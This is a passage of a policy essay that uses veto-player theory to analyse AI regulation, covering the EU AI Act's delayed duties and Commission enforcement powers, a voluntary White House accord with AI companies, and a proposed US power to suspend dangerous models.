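Either the Parliament or enough governments in the Council could have kept the original date by doing nothing, but neither did. As with the reversion point of 80 in the earlier example, a strict default lasts only while at least one veto player prefers it to the alternatives. The default may still affect how far the players loosen the rule, and here the legislators postponed the duties without repealing them.

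In this case, the strictest players may have had good reasons to give way, since duties that nobody knows how to meet can produce paperwork without improving safety. But if companies expect another delay whenever they are unprepared, they have less reason to prepare, and a third date could become as doubtful as the first two.

### How far can an EU country go alone?

According to the AI Act's opening recital, member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly allows it. The exceptions are fairly specific. Countries may adopt laws that protect workers better when employers use AI, and they may set stricter limits than the Act does on remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places.

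National authorities also have an emergency power. If a high-risk system complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they can require its operator to address the risk. The Commission then reviews whether the national measure was justified. A country can therefore impose new limits before seeking approval, but only on particular systems.

For the claimant in Lisbon, the EU's data protection regulation may matter more, because it lets member states add conditions on the use of health data. Portugal could probably use this power to restrict how insurers send medical letters to outside services, whether an agent or a clerk sends them. A general Portuguese limit on AI agents would be much harder to defend. An agent that only processes claims may also fall outside the AI Act's high-risk list, which covers the pricing of life and health insurance but does not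 mention claims handling.

### An accord that nobody can enforce

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 avoided most of these obstacles because it needed no legislator's consent. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

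This is close to the situation Underdal had in mind, since a company that refused to sign would have kept making its own decisions. The terms therefore had to suit the least willing company whose signature mattered. The published commitments concern how companies control and audit themselves, not the coordinated pace Amodei had called for. A signatory can leave without anyone's permission, whereas a company that disliked SB 53 would have to persuade California's legislators or a court.

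The accord could still help if the auditors find problems that companies then fix, or if legislators later copy its terms into law. It could also weaken demand for a statute by making it seem that the companies have already dealt with the matter.

### Giving urgent decisions to one body

For institutions that cannot act quickly, Tsebelis offers two options: accept occasional deadlock in exchange for stability, or give a single body the power to decide where speed matters and leave the rest of the system alone. His example of the second is American monetary policy, which Congress has handed to an independent agency.

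The EU has done something similar for general-purpose AI models, which developers can adapt to many tasks. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for developers of these models. It can demand documents and test a model itself. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's sale, or withdraw it from the market. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

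None of these decisions needs a vote of the Parliament or the Council. National authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers, and a panel of independent scientists can formally alert it to a risk. Neither can force it to act, and both are closer to auditors than to veto players.

The FRONTIER Act would create a comparable power in the United States by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack causing at least $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. LawAI has argued that without such a power, officials might rely on older ones that were not designed for these models and that give developers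 no due process.

A single body acting alone will wrongly suspend more models. Suppose it correctly suspends 80 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly suspends 10 per cent of safe ones. If 2 of every 100 models it reviews are dangerous, it will suspend about six safe models for every dangerous one. If three such bodies judged independently and all had to agree, like the three checks on the insurer's letters, they would suspend almost no safe models but would miss about half of the dangerous ones. Short suspension orders and quick appeals reduce the harm from a single body's errors.

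Better information would reduce both kinds of error, but it is hard to get. Chatham House notes that most regulators lack the computing power to test leading models independently, so they depend on what developers report or on access that developers grant voluntarily. These regulators may hesitate to use a power as drastic as withdrawal.

Concentrating the power in the Commission also affects accountability. Voters do not elect the Commission directly, and it has goals besides safety, including the competitiveness of European industry. A developer or foreign government that opposes a restriction has only one institution to persuade. Courts can review a decision to restrict a model, but they are much less likely to review a decision not to.

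Andersson and Lindvall (2018) use a formal model to compare how governments with shared and concentrated power handle crises and long-term investments. They find a trade-off that depends on how polarised the parties are and how large a change the crisis requires. Under some conditions, governments with shared power handle both crises and investments better. The case for a single decision-maker is therefore strongest in a narrow class of emergencies, which would exclude most problems with the insurer's agent. A leak of medical letters would probably be too small for the American order to apply. The EU's powers over models would apply only if the fault lay in the model, so the insurer's national regulators would have to deal with leaks that had other causes.

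The AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, so it can restrict a model without the agreement of 27 governments. If the Commission fails to act, other public bodies have limited room to step in. A member state that thinks a model is dangerous cannot enforce those rules itself.
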